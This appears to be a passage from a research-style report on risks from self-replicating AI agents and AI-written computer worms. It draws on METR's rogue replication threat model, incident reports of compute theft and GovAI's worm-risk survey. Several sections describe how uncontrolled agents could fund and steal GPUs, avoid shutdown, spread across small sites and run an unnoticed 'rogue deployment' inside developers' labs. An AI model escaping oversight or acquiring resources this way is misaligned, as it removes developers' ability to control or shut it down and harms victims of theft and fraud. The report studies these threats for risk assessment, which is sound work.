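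The susceptible population N for an agent that copies its weights to every host is therefore between 10,000 and 250,000. The upper end is between the 75,000 machines Slammer infected and the 359,000 Code Red infected. The scarcity of GPUs makes an outbreak of that size harder but doesn't rule one out.

An agent that shares its model needs fewer suitable hosts. Guan and colleagues' two GPUs supported about 20 copies, so 10,000 captured GPUs might support 100,000 copies, most of them on ordinary computers. An attacker can probably find and keep far fewer than N GPUs. The mining operation that Black Lotus Labs discovered reached 3,400 servers, many of which may have had no GPU.

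### Is there a decisive barrier?

*The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (METR, 2024) describes hypothetical AI agents that nobody controls, which earn or steal money, acquire computing power and try to avoid being shut down. METR's researchers found no decisive barrier to such agents getting GPUs by theft or purchase.

They argue that if agents captured 5% of the market for a common fraud, in which criminals use email to trick companies into sending payments, they would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Each $100 million would rent about 2,900 to 4,600 H100s for a year at the prices that Air and colleagues give. If data-centre suppliers refused to serve them, the agents could buy gaming GPUs from ordinary shops. They could also spread their hardware across many small sites, so that the police would have to find each one separately.

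An agent would probably earn much less from legal work than from crime. The security blog *Root Cause* calls it doubtful that an agent could earn enough legally to train new models, but treats crime as a more plausible source of income and puts the average ransomware payment in 2024 at about $5 million. That sum would rent roughly 140 to 230 H100s for a year, which is enough to run many copies of an existing model but far too little to train a new one that competes with the leading companies' models.

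Sceptics reply that crime may be hard to stop, but spending the proceeds on computing power is easier to police. Governments could require companies that sell or rent large amounts of it to verify their customers' identities. In 2024, customers could rent eight-H100 servers with almost no identity check, so the rules could be made much stricter. Stolen cloud accounts weaken this reply, because the real account holder has already passed any identity check. Cisco Talos found credentials for Amazon's cloud service on about a quarter of the 766 hosts in its investigation.

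Agents also become harder to hide as their population grows. A population that runs on 10,000 GPUs has to pay for them, power them and send data between them, all of which leaves traces. The thefts from 2025 and 2026 fit this pattern fairly well. An operation that takes a little from each of many victims can last for months, while $82,000 of extra charges on one small account stands out within days. METR's stolen key is an exception, but only because METR's own use was already so heavy that the extra use was less noticeable.

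The sceptics also expect that governments and companies could shut rogue agents out of most of the GPU supply, especially as new chips replace old ones and suppliers track chips more carefully. Some people who take the threat seriously agree, and argue only that getting rid of every agent would be difficult, even with a serious international effort.

These positions are closer than they appear. A rogue population's 10,000 GPUs would be less than 0.1% of the data-centre GPUs that Nvidia shipped in four years. The population could not keep up with the leading AI companies, which would keep improving their models and defences. But 10,000 GPUs are more than enough to run many capable AI hackers. The shortage of GPUs is therefore a reason to worry less about agents overtaking their developers, but not about a persistent criminal botnet.

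### What has changed since 2024

When METR published its analysis, the argument that attackers could steal computing power was mostly theoretical, although they had already broken into thousands of Ray servers. There is now much better evidence that people can steal both hardware and model access on a large scale. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes intruders doing both on exposed LiteLLM servers, where they mined cryptocurrency and collected credentials. An agent that took over such a server could use the stolen keys to access a model and the server to attack other machines.

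Attackers have also automated more of the work. In May 2026, a second group targeted METR and relied heavily on AI agents to search its public systems for flaws. METR thinks the group wanted money and may have been looking for access to frontier models. As far as METR can tell, the group didn't get in, but METR turned off nearly all its public services while it investigated. As with the thefts, people appear to have been behind the campaign. None of these reports describes an agent that stole computing power to keep itself running.

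The possibility that an agent might do so has become more realistic. In 2026, METR studied the most capable models inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Progress Report* (2026) concludes it is plausible that AI agents working inside these companies could set up a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents that keep running by themselves without anyone's knowledge, and that they might have a reason to. Such agents would already be on some of the best hardware in the world and would not need to move any weights. But their developer owns the machines and can switch them off, so the agents would depend on going unnoticed, much like the miners on the Ray clusters.

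## AI-written small worms and what forecasters expect

An attacker can also use AI to find a flaw and write an ordinary worm. Model size does not limit how this worm spreads, because the worm needs no model after its release.

The attacker has to pay for that work only once. GovAI assumes that an individual professional hacker can spend up to $10,000 on an operation. At the rental prices Air and colleagues give, that would rent ten H100s for 10 to 17 days, and ten is roughly the number GLM-5.2 needs at 8 bits. A model far too large to run on a camera could therefore help write a worm that infects cameras.

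The model's skill is a bigger obstacle than its running costs. GovAI describes a test in which Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.6 write exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser. Several hundred attempts cost about $4,000 and produced two exploits that worked, but only with some of the browser's protections removed. Claude Mythos, which Anthropic previewed in April 2026, produced 181 for the same flaws.

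### What a small worm gives up

| | AI-written worm | Agent that copies its weights |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Kilobytes to a few megabytes | Several gigabytes to hundreds |
| What a host needs | The right flaw and a little memory | A usable flaw and enough memory and speed for the model |
| Doubling time | Seconds to hours, going by past worms | About an hour at best between servers, perhaps days on cheap devices |
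| Adapting to a new host | Only in ways its author planned | Can work out a new attack |
| Effect of patching a flaw | Closes the only way in, unless the worm has several | Closes one way in |

The worm is small but cannot adapt. The Lithuanian news site Lrytas, in *Savarankiškai „mąstantis“ virusas* (2026), reports that Guan and colleagues say their work shows how AI can help malware adapt to unfamiliar surroundings instead of relying on one flaw chosen in advance. A conventional worm fails on a machine without that flaw, even if the machine has an easily guessed password such as "admin".

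A worm's author can partly make up for this by including several exploits. EternalRocks, a 2017 worm, used seven hacking tools leaked from the US National Security Agency (NSA), while WannaCry used two. But the author must have every exploit ready before release, whereas an agent can read about a new flaw afterwards and use it.

Patching does less to stop a fast worm. A worm that exploited a flaw unknown to the software's maker would start spreading before a patch existed. If 10 million machines had the flaw, and the worm kept up Code Red's initial pace without running short of targets, it would spread from a single host to all of them in about 14 hours. GovAI estimates that 90% of the users of widely used software install a patch within two weeks to three months. Patches would therefore come too late to prevent most infections, though they would protect cleaned machines from reinfection.

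AI also makes delays in installing patches more dangerous. Attackers can study a patch to find the flaw it fixes, but turning that knowledge into an exploit used to take days or weeks. Mythos wrote exploits for 18 of 21 recently patched flaws in the core of Windows, the first within 31 minutes of the patch's release. These exploits only showed that the flaws were usable, so an attacker would still have had to build a worm around them.

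### Is the exploit really the hard part?

GovAI argues that the main obstacle to creating a worm like WannaCry is getting an elite exploit, which it defines as one that works on more than 10 million systems. According to public reporting, NSA analysts spent nearly a year on EternalBlue, the exploit behind WannaCry and NotPetya. GovAI estimates that this work cost $182,000 to $910,000, depending on whether one person or five worked on it. The part of a worm that encrypts or wipes files sells for about $1,000.

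The timing of past attacks supports this. GovAI examined a dataset of 17 major worms from 1998 to 2023, and the only two after 2009 were WannaCry and NotPetya. Both appeared within about ten weeks of the leak that made EternalBlue public.

But the leak is also evidence that the rest of the work is difficult. Anyone could download EternalBlue for free, yet no hobbyist or criminal group used it to build a worm as damaging as those two. Even the North Korean state hackers behind WannaCry made many mistakes in its code. GovAI's estimates of the work that went into WannaCry, apart from the exploit, range from 3 to 25 person-months. An AI that could write elite exploits would probably be good at this programming too, so it might remove both obstacles.

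### How GovAI splits the risk

GovAI's risk model covers worms that encrypt, wipe or corrupt data on many machines. It divides attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most capable states, and estimates three things:

- **Capability** is the probability that an attacker in the class could build such a worm within a year.
- **Willingness** is the probability that at least one attacker in the class would release it if they could.
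- **Damage** is the economic cost of one attack.

For each class, the probability of an attack in a given year is

p = capability × willingness

and the expected damage from the first major attack is

(1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)) × damage

Each (1 − p) is the probability that a class does not attack. Their product is the probability that no class attacks, so subtracting it from 1 gives the probability of at least one attack. The model stops at the first attack because that attack could prompt better defences or inspire imitators.

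GovAI estimated the damage at $1 billion to $150 billion. The upper figure draws on scenarios from the insurance market Lloyd's, in which a worm encrypts roughly 30 to 73 million computers. Data on past damage is poor. To calculate NotPetya's cost per machine, GovAI assumes about 664,000 infections, a number inferred from one anonymous expert's estimate. Microsoft put the total below 20,000, which would make the cost per machine more than 30 times as high.

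### The survey

For the other two quantities, GovAI combined its own estimates with a pilot survey it ran with the Forecasting Research Institute. They invited 33 people and paid participants about $700 each on average. Some were experts in cybersecurity and AI, and the rest were superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. All received a 16-page summary of GovAI's research that left out its estimates.

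Thirteen superforecasters and eight experts took part in the first wave, in July and August 2025, with two of the experts answering a shorter version. They estimated the risk in 2026 if AI made no further progress, and again if AI enabled a quarter of individual professional hackers to develop an elite exploit in three months. Respondents thought there were 10,000 to 100,000 such hackers, so the second scenario gives 2,500 to 25,000 people this ability. It also assumes that the model has no safeguards and that anyone can download it.

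| Median estimate for 2026 | No further AI progress | AI enables elite exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage: experts | About 12% | 41% |
| The same: superforecasters | About 5% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all such worms: experts | $15 billion | $67 billion |
| The same: superforecasters | $10 billion | $33 billion |

The 12% and 5% follow from the increases that GovAI reports, which are 3.5-fold and threefold.

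GovAI considers the forecasters' estimates of damage without AI progress implausible, because major worms caused only about $1 billion a year on average between 2009 and 2025. Very unlikely disasters may explain much of the difference. The median superforecaster gave a 0.1% chance of damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion. That alone adds $1 billion to $10 billion to the expected damage, and nobody can check whether 0.1% is right.

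The second wave, in December 2025 and January 2026, again had 13 superforecasters but only 4 experts. They answered questions about each class of attacker over a full year. The table gives the experts' median answer first and the superforecasters' median answer second. Both assume no further progress in AI.

| Attackers | Can develop an elite exploit | Can build the rest of the worm | At least one would release it |
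|---|---|---|---|
| Individual hobbyists | 0% / 0% | 0% / 1% | 90% / 99% |
| Individual professionals | 0% / 0.5% | 0% / 7% | 85% / 99% |
| Teams of 10 experienced hackers | 1% / 25% | 5% / 50% | 60% / 90% |
| State-level teams of 100 | 27% / 70% | 55% / 95% | 57% / 18% |
| State-level teams of 1,000 | 94% / 95% | 98% / 99% | 35% / 5% |

So the people most willing to release a worm are the least able to build one. AI could give them that ability without making anyone more malicious.

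Putting these medians into the formula gives about a 38% chance of an attack per year for the experts and 26% for the superforecasters. GovAI's own medians give about 4%. These figures are rough because multiplying medians doesn't give the median of what each person would have calculated. GovAI's figure is lower mostly because it expects potential attackers to be less willing to release such a worm. For each of the three classes made up of organised groups or states, it puts the chance that any member would do so at only 3% to 4%, because members would risk retaliation, arrest or damage to their own side.

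The historical record fits GovAI's view somewhat better. The expected number of major attacks from 2009 to 2025 is six or seven at 38% a year and less than one at 4%. There were two, but both came from the same leak, so they are weak evidence about how often such attacks happen.

### What the respondents were judging

GovAI restricted its study to worms that cannot rewrite their own code after release. It mentions agents that change themselves to get around defences as a separate threat that needs its own research. The estimates, including the 41%, therefore apply to worms like WannaCry and not to self-replicating AI.

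The risk model also does not include computing needs as a separate factor, and the estimates do not depend on whether an infected machine has a GPU. Computing needs could have affected the answers only indirectly, for example if a respondent doubted that a lone hacker could afford to run a powerful model while preparing the worm.

### How much a small survey can establish

Four experts are too few to represent a profession. Even if GovAI had picked them at random, there would be a one-in-eight chance that the profession's median view fell outside the range of their answers. GovAI instead recruited experts who were available, some of whom had also commented on drafts of the report. The superforecasters were a larger group, but in both groups, estimates of willingness ranged from near 0% to more than 60% for every class of attacker.

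A larger sample would help only if respondents were asked the same questions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries, but its questions covered 24 broad types of AI risk. It is also unclear how well superforecasters can substitute for scarce specialists. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) discussed using skilled forecasters in this role, but some doubted that the forecasters' skill would carry over to such technical and novel questions.

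The GovAI survey is most useful for showing what people disagree about and roughly how large they think the risk is. Both groups expected AI-written elite exploits to multiply the risk several times, so that conclusion doesn't depend on one person's answer. The survey can't show that the probability is 41% rather than 20%. No one can score the forecasts for the AI scenario, because it began with a hypothetical study at the end of 2025.

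The answers also predate Claude Mythos. The median expert expected AI to enable elite exploits on the scenario's scale in 2031 or 2032, and the median superforecaster in 2029 or 2030 (GovAI's summary and main text give different years). GovAI now thinks these dates look too late. As of mid-2026, it knew of no single Mythos exploit that met all its criteria for an elite exploit, though one failed only because too few machines ran the affected software. It could not rule out that releasing a freely downloadable model as capable as Mythos would bring about the scenario.

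### Forecasts about replicating agents

Zhou and Freeman's October 2026 forecast concerns agents that copy themselves, but it estimates only when they might become possible. GovAI's respondents estimated how likely an attack was and what it would cost. Self-copying agents could become possible when forecast and still do little damage if nobody released them or they spread too slowly.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a later survey, from May and June 2026, in which experts and superforecasters thought AI was more likely than not to cause a major harmful event by 2050. That forecast covers many possible causes, so it doesn't show whether worms or replicating agents are the greater danger.

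### Will elite exploits stay scarce?

If AI makes elite exploits easy to obtain, a small worm is the more attractive weapon for most attackers because it can spread faster than an agent and reach machines that can't run a model. If such exploits stay scarce, agents have an advantage because they can use reused passwords, careless settings and old, unpatched flaws instead.

GovAI expects the balance between attackers and defenders to shift over time. At first, AI speeds up writing exploits more than installing patches, so the risk probably rises for a few weeks or months after a more capable model comes out. Later, software makers can use the same models to remove flaws before they release a product. GovAI thinks defenders might begin to benefit after 6 to 12 months, as new software replaces old. This would help least with devices that never get new software, such as cheap TV boxes.

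Respondents disagreed about how much a developer could do in the meantime. The median expert and superforecaster both thought the risk would be lower than with an open release if the developer kept the model's weights private, with safeguards against misuse, or gave trusted defenders the model four months before everyone else. Several respondents doubted that four months was long enough to find and patch so many flaws, and some expected the later open release to cancel much of the benefit.
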